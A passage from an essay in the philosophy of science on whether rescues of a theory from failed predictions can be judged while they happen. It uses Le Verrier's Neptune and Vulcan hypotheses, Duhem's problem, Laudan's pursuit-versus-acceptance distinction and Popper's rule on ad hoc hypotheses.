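# Whether scientists can tell a fruitful rescue of a theory from a degenerating one while it is happening

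## Rescuing a theory from a failed prediction

When an observation contradicts a scientific theory, scientists usually keep the theory and change something else. They recheck an instrument, drop a simplifying assumption, or propose an object that nobody has yet seen. A rescue is any such change made so that a theory survives a failed prediction, and the word implies neither praise nor blame. Some rescues have led to discoveries, and others have led to years of excuses. In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice protected Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unseen planet. The first, Neptune, was found, but the second, Vulcan, does not exist. Philosophers have disagreed since the early twentieth century about whether anyone can tell the good rescues from the bad before the outcome is known.

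### Where the blame can fall

A theory on its own predicts almost nothing that an observer could check. To predict a planet's position on a given night from Newton's laws, an astronomer also needs assumptions about which other bodies are nearby, what their masses are, and how the telescope's optics affect what it shows. These assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses. They are not part of the theory being tested, but scientists need them to derive a prediction from it. An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together predict.

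Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses and P for the prediction. The logic of a failed test is then short:

- T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ together entail P.
- P is false.
- So at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem, who illustrated it in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a dispute about light. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarised ray is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener set out to refute him. If Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. Wiener ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that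 Neumann was wrong.

But Wiener had also used four other premises, which Duhem lists: that light consists of simple periodic vibrations, that these run at right angles to the ray, that their average kinetic energy measures the intensity of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that giving up the third was enough to save Neumann's assumption. If the average potential energy measures intensity instead, the vibration can have the direction Neumann assumed, and the absence of the bands is expected.

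Neumann's assumption and the four auxiliaries can each be true or false, which gives 32 possible combinations. Wiener's result rules out only the combination in which all five are true. Neumann's assumption is true in 15 of the remaining 31, and logic alone does not rank those 31.

Duhem did not deny that a physicist may still blame Neumann's hypothesis. But doing so assumes that every other premise is true, so the refutation is only as secure as the physicist's confidence in those premises. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

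### How much the logic permits

Logic does not show which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails, but it doesn't follow that any theory can survive any evidence. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine came close to this claim in the mid-twentieth century, when he wrote that a person could hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough adjustments to other beliefs. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that readers have wrongly attributed the same claim to Duhem, who held only that nobody can conclusively refute a hypothesis in isolation.

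Larry Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* distinguishes two meanings of "saving a theory." The first is making the theory logically compatible with the awkward result, which is always easy because one can delete an auxiliary hypothesis without replacing it. The second is finding a replacement that, together with the theory, entails the result. Poincaré did this for Neumann, which required some physics. No rule of logic guarantees that such a replacement exists for every theory, let alone a believable one. Duhem nevertheless made a stronger claim about Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which counted against the theory that light is a stream of particles. He wrote that physicists would undoubtedly have built a particle optics to fit the result if they had cared to. This claim relies on the ingenuity of physicists and does not follow from Duhem's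 problem.

Laudan's larger complaint is that Quine's followers treat whatever is logically possible as if it were reasonable. People can hold on to a belief against any evidence, but nobody has shown that doing so is always rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* contains the reply, on Quine's behalf, that the rules of good reasoning Laudan wants to use are themselves beliefs, as open to revision as any other, so he cannot take them for granted. That may be right, but a physicist deciding what to do about a missing interference band doesn't usually doubt the rules of inference. She needs to know which of several logically permitted changes the evidence favours, and Duhem's problem leaves open whether anything could tell her. Duhem thought something could. "Pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments," he wrote, in a line Laudan uses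 as the epigraph to his essay.

### Rescues as ordinary practice

Most rescues are too small for anyone to record. A chemist whose thermometer gives an absurd reading suspects the thermometer. A geneticist who fails to find the predicted effect of a gene wonders whether other genes affected the result. Both sensibly keep the better-supported belief and question the weaker one.

Some larger rescues have also gone well. In the 1920s beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus throws out an electron, seemed to break the law of conservation of energy because the electrons carried away less energy than the nucleus had lost. Some physicists were ready to say that energy is conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried off the difference. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* counts this particle, the neutrino, among many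 unknown entities that physicists have rightly invoked to preserve a prevailing theory. Dark matter is a rescue still under way. Under the standard theory of gravity, the visible matter in galaxies cannot explain how they rotate. Most experts add invisible matter, although a minority would rather change the theory.

It would be absurd to ban all rescues of a theory or to allow them all. If scientists dropped a theory at its first anomaly, they would have few theories left, and they would have given up conservation of energy and missed the neutrino. But a theory that its defenders can always repair by changing auxiliary hypotheses is, as Gershman (2018) puts it in *How to never be wrong*, on a slippery slope toward unfalsifiability, where no observation could count against it.

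### Three questions that look like one

Someone who asks whether a rescue is a good one may want to know any of three things:

- Is the rescue likely to be true?
- Is it worth working on?
- Should scientists now give up the theory?

People often confuse whether a rescue is true with whether the theory it protects is true, and the answers can differ. Neptune, which was proposed to rescue Newton's theory, exists, yet the theory is false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A true rescue therefore does not establish the theory. A false rescue does not refute it either, because the fault may lie in another auxiliary assumption that nobody has checked.

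The literature on the difference between "likely to be true" and "worth working on" starts from a distinction that Laudan drew in 1977, which *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) summarizes. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, for instance when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. To pursue a theory is to spend effort developing and testing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Achinstein on what that effort includes: stating the hypothesis precisely, connecting it with others, applying it to new areas, drawing out consequences and checking them. He does not include believing the hypothesis, or even thinking it probable.

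Laudan proposed separate standards for accepting a theory and for pursuing it because a new theory has had less testing than an established one. If scientists could work only on what they had good reason to believe, nobody could rationally start on anything new. Under his standards, scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, and may always pursue the one that is solving them fastest. Suppose an old research tradition has solved a hundred problems of equal weight and adds one a year, while a new one has solved ten and adds five a year. By Laudan's standards, a scientist should accept the old one and can reasonably work on the new one.

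Fischer objects that Laudan's rule gives little help in advance, because Laudan does not say how to count problems or how to weigh a large one against several small ones, and a new idea has hardly any rate of progress to measure. This last difficulty applies to any recently proposed rescue.

Another approach, which goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, compares expected gains with costs. In its simplest form, let p be the probability that a hypothesis is right, G the value of learning that it is right, F the value of learning that it is wrong, and C the cost of finding out. The work is worth doing when

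pG + (1 − p)F > C.

A hypothesis with a small p can pass this test if the search takes few resources or if failure would teach a great deal. Duerr and Fischer cite the Higgs boson as a case where both G and F were large, because physicists expected to learn something important from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not the particle turned up. Likewise, an unseen planet can be worth a few nights of telescope time even if it is unlikely to exist. Duerr and Fischer do not expect anyone to assign exact numbers, and they leave the weighing to competent judgement. They also point out that the standards for pursuing an idea are not just weaker versions of the standards for accepting it. A loose analogy may be a fair reason to explore an idea even though it is a poor reason to believe it, and a field can pursue two incompatible ideas at once without contradicting itself.

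Current disputes show how easily people confuse reasons to work on a theory with reasons to believe it. String theory, which treats the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, has no direct experimental support, and testing it directly would take energies far beyond those of any existing accelerator. Some critics attribute its popularity to groupthink, while the philosopher Richard Dawid concludes that physicists have begun to assess theories by new, non-empirical methods. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, argues that both sides make this confusion. The promise of uniting gravity with the other forces may be an excellent reason to work on string theory but very little reason to believe it. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, finds a similar pattern in sixteenth-century astronomy and in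 twentieth-century geology and biology. Scientists who seemed to disagree about which theory was doing best were often disagreeing about which had the better future, or about which problems mattered most.

Giving up a theory involves two decisions, whether to stop accepting it and whether to stop developing it. Scientists can stop accepting a theory while some of them go on developing it, or keep using it for calculations long after anyone thinks it worth developing. Acceptance in Laudan's sense is also a choice among the available theories, so a field with no rival theory may reasonably keep the one it has, even when every rescue so far looks doubtful. Penn and Bauer describe support for a scientific project as an allocation that shifts over time rather than a single verdict on its worth. A community can, for example, move a tenth of its effort to a rival this year and more the next.

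### What "at the time" means

Judging a rescue at the time means using only the evidence and theories available on a given date. A physicist judging Pauli's proposed neutrino in 1931 could use the measured energies of the electrons and the long record of energy conservation everywhere else, but not the particle's detection in 1956. She might also have known that Pauli himself feared nobody would ever detect it, which would have made the proposal look much worse then than it does in a textbook now.

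The restriction covers theories as well as data. Nobody assessing the Vulcan hypothesis in 1860 could compare it with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. But a measurement in a published catalogue still counts as available evidence, even if no one had thought to look it up.

Philosophers call a choice transiently underdetermined when current evidence does not settle it but later evidence might. Duhem's problem, as scientists meet it, is mostly of this sort, and time often resolves it. The dispute is over what anyone can know before then. To tell fruitful rescues from degenerating ones, scientists need to sort them better than guesswork would over many cases, but they need not be certain about any one. A judgement about a rescue can be sound when it is made and still turn out wrong, just as a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has not made a mistake if the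 day stays dry.

The cosmologist Ofer Lahav and the philosopher Michela Massimi, quoted in Science News, say that it is "never clear" whether to change the auxiliary assumptions or the main theory, and they cite the two planets as proof. But the two cases show only that the strategy alone is no guide, since it succeeded once and failed once. Whether the evidence for the two planets was equally good on the relevant dates is a separate, historical question.

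### Who thinks the difference shows early

Three groups hold that scientists can see the difference while a rescue is under way. Karl Popper and his successors offer the rule that a sound rescue has new, testable consequences. Duhem relied on trained judgement, which he called good sense. Ivanova (2010), in *Pierre Duhem's Good Sense as a guide to Theory Choice*, reads this as an attempt to explain how choosing a theory can be rational without following rules. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, think that a scientist can calculate how much to blame each assumption for the failed prediction. Imre Lakatos held that scientists can judge only over time, by whether a series of changes keeps predicting new facts (a progressive series) or stops doing so (a degenerating one). Paul Feyerabend replied that this standard forbids nothing unless it sets a time limit. Thomas Kuhn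 observed that scientists live with anomalies for long periods and turn against a framework only when they lose confidence that it can solve them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford is the most pessimistic. He argues that the true explanation of an anomaly may be a theory that nobody has thought of yet, so scientists could compare all their options carefully and still be choosing among wrong ones.

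## Neptune and Vulcan as they looked before the outcome was known

Urbain Le Verrier, a French specialist in the mathematics of planetary motion, argued for both unseen planets. In the summer of 1846 he could tell observers where to point a telescope to find the one beyond Uranus. In 1859 his calculations suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was pulling on Mercury, but he could not tell from them where it was or whether it was one body or many.

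### Uranus, 1781 to 1846

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers later recognised it in 17 older records, the earliest from 1690, in which observers had mistaken it for a star. The old sightings covered much more of the planet's long orbit than the newer ones did, but no single orbit fitted both sets. Alexis Bouvard discarded the old sightings as unreliable when he prepared his tables of the planet's motion, published in 1821, but Uranus soon departed from the positions the tables predicted.

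*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how the error in Uranus's predicted position grew towards 1800, levelled off, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s. By then it was between 50 and 100 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across, so the error was tiny, but it was much too large for astronomers to attribute to their instruments.

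Astronomers had several possible explanations for Uranus's irregular orbit. Errors in the old sightings could not explain why the new ones did not fit either. A comet might have struck Uranus around 1781, but a single blow could not explain why the orbit kept changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a heavy moon circling Uranus fitted the positions recorded over more than a century. That left an unseen planet, which Bouvard had already suspected, or a fault in Newton's law of gravity. In the 1820s the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel considered whether gravity might act differently on different bodies. Experiments counted against this idea, and astronomers had dropped it by the 1840s, according to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014). George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected instead that Newton's law might fail at great distances,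 according to Science News.

Le Verrier had little patience with most of these explanations. He wrote that people had "simply followed the inclination of their imagination" (translated in Berche and Medina 2024, *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*). But he never tested Airy's idea that the law of gravity might need changing. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar 2017) quotes his reason from the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences. Astronomers had blamed the law for unexplained motions before, and closer study had always shown that it was not at fault, so he thought it should be changed only after every other explanation had failed.

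### From the errors to a position

Le Verrier began in 1845 by recalculating how Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus. This reduced the errors in Uranus's predicted positions but did not eliminate them. He then reworked the old sightings, added 262 modern ones, and asked what planet would explain the remaining errors. This was difficult because the true orbit of Uranus was also uncertain. In a modern treatment that Krajnović summarises, the problem has seven unknowns, three for the unseen planet and four for Uranus.

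A heavy, distant planet would disturb Uranus much as a lighter, closer one would, so Le Verrier first had to assume a distance. He used the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets with no theory behind it, and put the planet about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. On 1 June 1846 he published a position he thought accurate to about 10 degrees. On 31 August he published a full orbit and a mass, and predicted that a good telescope would show a disc 3.3 arcseconds wide. With this planet included, the errors for both old and new sightings of Uranus fell to a few arcseconds.

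John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, was working independently on the same problem. In the autumn of 1845 he gave results to James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, and to Airy. Airy asked Adams whether the proposed planet also explained an error that Airy himself had measured in Uranus's distance from the Sun, but Adams did not reply. Airy asked Le Verrier the same question in June 1846 and got a convincing answer almost at once. In a note supposedly left at Airy's observatory in October 1845, Adams placed the planet within two degrees of its true position, but historians doubt the note's date. His later predicted positions ranged over about 20 degrees, and he published nothing until after the discovery.

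The agreement between the two men persuaded Airy that a search was worthwhile, and Challis began one on 29 July. He recorded the planet three times without recognising it. Elsewhere, the US Naval Observatory turned down a proposal to search, astronomers in Paris made a half-hearted attempt, and Johann Encke, who directed the Berlin Observatory, thought little of the theory. Two years later, Le Verrier complained that almost nobody had been willing to believe him in 1846.

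On 18 September Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, Encke's assistant. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They looked for a disc but could not find one. D'Arrest then suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart, and they soon found a star that was not on it. The next night the star had moved. It was 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from the position Le Verrier had predicted.

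The predicted orbit was much less accurate than the predicted position. The table gives Krajnović's figures, with distances in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Period (years) | 217.4 | 227.3 | 164.8 |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
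| Mass (millionths of the Sun's) | 110 | 150 | 52 |

Le Verrier had also stated limits for the planet's mean distance from the Sun, 35.04 to 37.90 AU, and Neptune lies well outside them. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". In Paris, Jacques Babinet proposed another planet beyond Neptune to explain the mismatch.

Le Verrier replied that Neptune had disturbed Uranus noticeably only between 1812 and 1842. His method had to get the planet's direction right for those years, because nothing could compensate for a wrong direction. But it could place the planet too far away and compensate by making it too massive, which is what had happened. He was largely right. Both predicted orbits run close to Neptune's real path in the decades that mattered. Once observations of Neptune's newly found moon had given the planet's mass, Peirce calculated its pull and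 accepted that it explained Uranus's motion, including the 1690 sighting that had troubled Le Verrier and Adams most. This was a better test than the discovery itself, because it showed that the planet Galle had found near the predicted place was heavy enough and close enough to have caused the errors in Uranus's predicted positions.

### Mercury in 1859

Mercury's orbit is an oval, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves slowly forward as the other planets pull on it. Le Verrier calculated that they should move it by 526.7 arcseconds per century. He checked this against 21 transits of Mercury across the face of the Sun, which observers had timed between 1697 and 1848. The timings differed from his theory by too much for him to blame such experienced observers. In September 1859 he announced that adding 38 arcseconds per century to the perihelion's motion would bring his theory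 to within a second of every timing.

*On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) explains how Le Verrier arrived at this figure. Transits happen only in May and November, when Mercury is in two different parts of its orbit. The November transits needed small corrections, while the May transits needed much larger ones that grew over the years. A change in the orbit's shape could have contributed to this pattern, but Le Verrier set that aside because of 397 other observations of Mercury made in Paris, and attributed the whole effect to the perihelion's advance.

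Le Verrier first considered whether Venus might be a tenth heavier than astronomers thought. The extra mass would account for the unexplained 38 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but it would also change the tilt of the Earth's axis faster than observations allowed. That left some unknown influence, perhaps a planet inside Mercury's orbit. He recognized that someone should have noticed such a planet crossing the Sun, so he suggested that there might instead be many bodies, each too small to see easily.

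### How alike the two proposals were

In both cases, Le Verrier had a discrepancy that he could not reasonably blame on the observers. After allowing for the known planets, he protected Newton's law by proposing matter that nobody had seen. The main alternative was a different law of gravity, which nobody had worked out in enough detail to compete. Observers could check both proposals. Vulcan even had one advantage, because the same move had recently succeeded with Neptune. Encke, once a doubter, had told Le Verrier that Neptune was the "most outstanding conceivable proof" of universal gravitation.

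But the two anomalies contained very different amounts of information. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in the early 1820s, so the pull first sped Uranus up and then held it back. The resulting pattern of errors depended on where Neptune was, and Le Verrier could work backwards from it to a direction. For Mercury he had only a steady rate. If a hidden mass m circles the Sun at a distance R, well inside Mercury's own distance a, and M is the Sun's mass, then Mercury's perihelion advances in each orbit by roughly

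(3π/2) × (m/M) × (R/a)².

The 38 arcseconds therefore determine only the product of m and R². A planet at half the distance would need four times the mass, and a ring of small bodies would produce the same effect as a planet. The formula does not depend on where the planet is along its orbit, so Le Verrier had no position to send to observers.

The lack of sightings also counted more against Vulcan than against Neptune. Through a telescope, Neptune looks like one faint star among thousands, and in 1846 astronomers had few good charts to compare it with, so the fact that nobody had reported it was almost no evidence against it. Vulcan would have been close to the Sun, where astronomers had been looking for decades. The German observer Heinrich Schwabe had recorded sunspots on nearly every clear day since 1826, originally hoping to find a planet inside Mercury's orbit. A planet large enough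 to explain the anomaly should have been visible crossing the Sun unless its orbit was steeply tilted.

Le Verrier's two suggestions for Mercury were also not equally easy to test. A search could rule out a single planet, but it could hardly rule out a swarm of bodies too small to see.

### The search for Vulcan, 1859 to 1908

In December 1859 Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small dark body cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier wondered why Lescarbault had kept quiet for nine months, and on 31 December he visited him unannounced to question him. Le Verrier came away convinced and reported the sighting to the Academy two days later.

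The report seemed to supply the position that Le Verrier lacked, but it had serious weaknesses. Lescarbault was the only person who had seen the body, and Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer who had been studying the Sun from Brazil at the same time, said that nothing had crossed it. Le Verrier also estimated the body's mass at about a seventeenth of Mercury's, so even if it was real, it could account for only a small part of the 38-arcsecond anomaly. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) puts the mass needed at about 1.6 times Mercury's, and concludes that people might have seen such a planet since antiquity. That calculation is modern, but Le Verrier already knew that Lescarbault's body was too light.

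The body did not return when Le Verrier had calculated it would. Reports of other dark spots crossing the Sun sustained interest, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list covering the years 1761 to 1865. Le Verrier fitted new orbits to some of these reports and named 22 March 1877 as a possible date for a transit. Astronomers in several countries watched and saw nothing, and Le Verrier died that September.

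Total eclipses offered another chance, because the Moon blocks the Sun's glare and makes nearby objects visible for a few minutes. During the eclipse of 29 July 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported unfamiliar objects near the Sun. The positions they reported did not agree well, and the astronomer Christian Peters argued that Watson had seen two known stars. In *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), Hall wrote that nobody had confirmed these discoveries, or Lescarbault's, to astronomers' satisfaction.

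Photography made the searches much more reliable because observers no longer had to decide quickly whether they recognized a point of light. The Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the Sun during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908. Charles Perrine compared the plates with star catalogues and found no planet. Anything he had missed would have been far too small to cause the unexplained part of Mercury's motion by itself, and the observatory's director, William Campbell, declared the search over. But a cloud of dust would not have shown up on the plates as a point of light.

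### What astronomers proposed instead

The anomaly in Mercury's orbit became harder to dismiss even as Vulcan became less plausible. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb obtained an advance of 42.95 arcseconds per century in 1882. He later used a different mix of observations and got 41.24. Both figures are slightly larger than Le Verrier's.

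In *The Elements of the Four Inner Planets and the Fundamental Constants* (1895), Newcomb went through the possible causes. A flattened Sun would move Mercury's perihelion, but measurements showed that the Sun was almost exactly round. A ring of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit would disturb other planets as well, an objection that Hall also raised. Newcomb also considered thinly spread matter like that which produces the zodiacal light, a faint glow along the plane of the planets' orbits. Of the arrangements of unseen matter he tried, only a ring of small planets outside Mercury's orbit fitted the observations, and he judged it "too improbable to be accepted".

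Asaph Hall, who had discovered the moons of Mars, proposed changing the law of gravity. Under Newton's law, the force falls with distance raised to an exponent of exactly 2, and the perihelion of an undisturbed planet stays fixed. If the exponent is 2 + δ, with δ very small, the perihelion advances by about 180 × δ degrees per orbit. Hall found that an exponent of 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's unexplained advance. It gives 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

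Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury, so the fit was no evidence for it. The test was whether the same exponent worked for other orbits. Berche and Medina write that it spoiled the results for the other planets, but the evidence for that was weak. Hall's exponent gives the Earth's perihelion an extra 10 arcseconds per century, close to the 11 that astronomers were quoting in 1915, and Newcomb used it provisionally in his own tables. The Moon was a much better test because it circles the Earth more than 1,300 times a century. Its orbit should have turned by about 140 extra arcseconds in that time, and in 1903 Ernest Brown's new theory of the Moon's motion ruled out that much.

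The most successful substitute came from the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger. In *Das Zodiakallicht und die empirischen Glieder in der Bewegung der innern Planeten* (1907), he attributed the anomaly to the dust that causes the zodiacal light. He described the dust as two flattened clouds, one inside Mercury's orbit and one reaching beyond the Earth's. Some of this dust was visible in the sky, as Vulcan never was, but the inner cloud, which produced most of the effect on Mercury, was too close to the Sun for anyone to see. To fit the motions of the four inner planets, Seeliger adjusted five quantities: the density of each cloud, two angles that set the tilt of the inner one, and a slow rotation of astronomers' frame of reference.

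In 1913 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter pointed out that the dust should also affect two things Seeliger had not considered, the Moon's motion and the slow change in the tilt of the Earth's axis to its orbit. Woltjer (1914) did the calculation in *On Seeliger's hypothesis about the anomalies in the motion*. The effect on the Moon was too small to detect. For the tilt, Newcomb had found a gap between observation and theory of −0.22 arcseconds per century, with a probable error of 0.18. Including the dust changed the gap to +0.28, which was slightly worse but not nearly bad enough to refute Seeliger. As late as April 1914, a rescue of Newton's theory fitted the motions of the planets, and an independent check had neither clearly counted against it nor supported it.

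New theories of gravity did no better. According to a survey quoted by Berche and Medina, early attempts by Henri Poincaré and others, based on Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, gave about a sixth of the observed advance. Gunnar Nordström's 1912 theory gave a shift one-sixth the observed size, but in the wrong direction. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried an early version of general relativity and got 18 arcseconds, but did not publish the result.

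On 18 November 1915 Einstein presented a new calculation. In modern notation, general relativity makes the perihelion advance in each orbit by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's mean distance and e the eccentricity of its orbit. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century, and the astronomers' figure that Einstein used was 45, give or take 5. Everything in the formula was already known from other measurements, so he had nothing to adjust. The agreement was poorer for the Earth and Mars, where he obtained 4 and 1 against quoted values of 11 and 9. But both planets have nearly circular orbits, which makes their perihelia hard to locate, and he gave those values little weight.

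### The state of the evidence by date

The row for 1846 describes the position just before Galle's observation, and the other four rows concern Mercury.

| Date | The rescue and what it predicted | What astronomers had tested | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1846 | A planet beyond Uranus, at a stated position, with a disc 3.3″ wide | It reduced the errors since 1690 to a few arcseconds; Challis's search had not yet recognised a planet | A law of gravity that fails at great distances, not worked out in detail |
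| 1859 | A planet or many small bodies inside Mercury's orbit, with no stated position | An extra 38″ per century fitted 21 transits; regular observers of the Sun had established no such planet | A heavier Venus, which conflicted with the tilt of the Earth's axis; a changed law of gravity |
| 1878 | Vulcan, on one of several possible orbits, visible in transits and eclipses | Lescarbault's body had not returned; nobody saw a transit on 22 March 1877; Watson's and Swift's sightings were in dispute | Many small bodies; a changed law of gravity |
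| About 1895 | Rings or thin clouds of matter, which should also disturb other planets | Newcomb had confirmed an advance of about 43″; he rejected the one ring that fitted as too improbable | Hall's exponent of 2.00000016, which the Moon had not yet ruled out |
| 1914 | Seeliger's dust, which should slightly affect the Moon and the tilt of the Earth's axis | Eclipse photographs showed no planet; Woltjer's check of the dust was indecisive | Relativistic theories of gravity, none of which gave the right figure; the Moon's motion had ruled out Hall's exponent |

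## The view that a good rescue can be recognised by its new testable content

Most of the rescues that astronomers proposed for Uranus and Mercury had consequences that someone could check, such as a disc in a telescope or a dark spot crossing the Sun. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that having such consequences separates a legitimate rescue from an excuse. His test is attractive because scientists can apply it as soon as someone proposes a rescue, before they know whether the rescue is true.

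### Popper's rule

Popper accepted that logic cannot stop anyone from protecting a theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), he lists four ways to do it. A defender can add a hypothesis that removes the conflict, change the definitions of the theory's terms, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist. Popper therefore proposed a rule that scientists should add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, meaning that the system forbids more possible observations than before. They should then treat the repaired system as new and test it again. He made an exception for harmless assumptions about single events, such as the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was wrong.

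The rule exists because it is too easy to fit a hypothesis to a result one already knows. Popper quotes the chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." A scientist who adjusts a hypothesis until it gives the observed result would have adjusted it differently had she observed something else, so she learns little from the agreement. A further consequence that she did not build in could turn out to be false, so checking it tests the hypothesis.

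Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, gives an example in which the rule works almost perfectly. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a mass of material broke away from Jupiter, passed close to the Earth several times as a comet, and became the planet Venus. These encounters supposedly parted the Red Sea and brought down the walls of Jericho. Other literate cultures of the time should have recorded catastrophes on that scale, but some that kept good records mentioned nothing of the kind. Velikovsky replied that those cultures had forgotten the events because they were so traumatic. His amended theory predicts missing records exactly where he already knew they were missing, and nothing else that historians could check. A reader could have seen this without knowing any astronomy or waiting for new evidence.

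### What counts as more content

Popper's own example of a bad rescue was less fortunate. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two arms of equal length, set at right angles, and looked for a difference in travel time due to the Earth's motion through the ether. They found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that objects shrink in the direction of their motion. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, and c is the speed of light, the round trip along an arm of length L should take

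- 2L / (c(1 − v²/c²)) if the arm points along the motion, and
- 2L / (c√(1 − v²/c²)) if it points across the motion.

If the first arm shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times become equal.

Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no other testable consequences. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it did. If the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂, the contraction leaves a time difference of

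2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)),

which should vary as the Earth's speed through the ether varies. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had looked for this variation and found nothing, so the contraction hypothesis by itself was not only testable but false. Popper admitted the mistake in a footnote and fell back on a weaker claim, that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

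Even a careful critic can miss a testable consequence. Popper missed one in his book, though Kennedy and Thorndike had published a test of it two years earlier, in 1932. Similarly, six years passed after Seeliger proposed his dust before de Sitter pointed out that it should affect the Moon. When a rescue is first proposed, scientists applying the rule can count only the consequences that somebody has noticed.

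Grünbaum also showed in 1976 that Popper had never managed to define "more content". Let T be Newton's theory, A the assumption that there are seven planets, and A′ the assumption that there are eight. Because A and A′ contradict each other, T with A′ does not simply add claims to those of T with A. The old system ruled out finding an eighth planet, and the new one ruled out finding that there isn't one. Neither set of forbidden observations contains the other, so replacing A with A′ did not increase content in Popper's sense. Worrall notes that Popper's numerical measure, which sets content equal to 1 minus probability, fails too, because Popper held that every universal theory has probability zero, which gives them all the same content.

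Worrall repairs this view by asking whether the revised system makes new testable predictions and whether they are correct, rather than by comparing total content. A prediction counts as new if it differs from those of the old system and from the data used to build the new hypothesis. Velikovsky's hypothesis of collective amnesia fails because the only prediction it adds repeats the data that prompted it. The Neptune hypothesis passes because Le Verrier inferred the planet from errors in the predicted orbit of Uranus, and observers then saw the planet itself.

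On this account, credit comes in degrees. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes stops and moves backwards. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a second circle, an epicycle, and adjust it to produce these loops. The epicycle then correctly implied that Mars is brightest in the middle of a loop. Copernicus obtained both results without adjusting anything, because in his system the Earth overtakes Mars as both circle the Sun. The motions of Mars therefore give Ptolemy's system some support, but they give Copernicus's more. This is a better account of evidence than Popper's, but scientists can no longer apply it when a rescue is proposed, because the amount of support depends on whether the predictions come true.

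### Four meanings of "ad hoc"

People who object to a rescue usually call it ad hoc. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*, counts eight meanings of the term, and then only after setting aside several others that he discusses separately. Four of them matter here:

- **Made for the purpose.** Someone introduced the hypothesis to remove a particular anomaly.
- **Not independently testable.** The hypothesis has no consequences that anyone could check apart from that anomaly. This is Popper's meaning.
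- **Tested without success.** The hypothesis has other consequences, but no test has confirmed them, because the tests failed or because nobody has done them yet. Grünbaum settled on this meaning in 1976.
- **Not fitting the rest of the theory.** Neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a reason to expect the hypothesis to be true.

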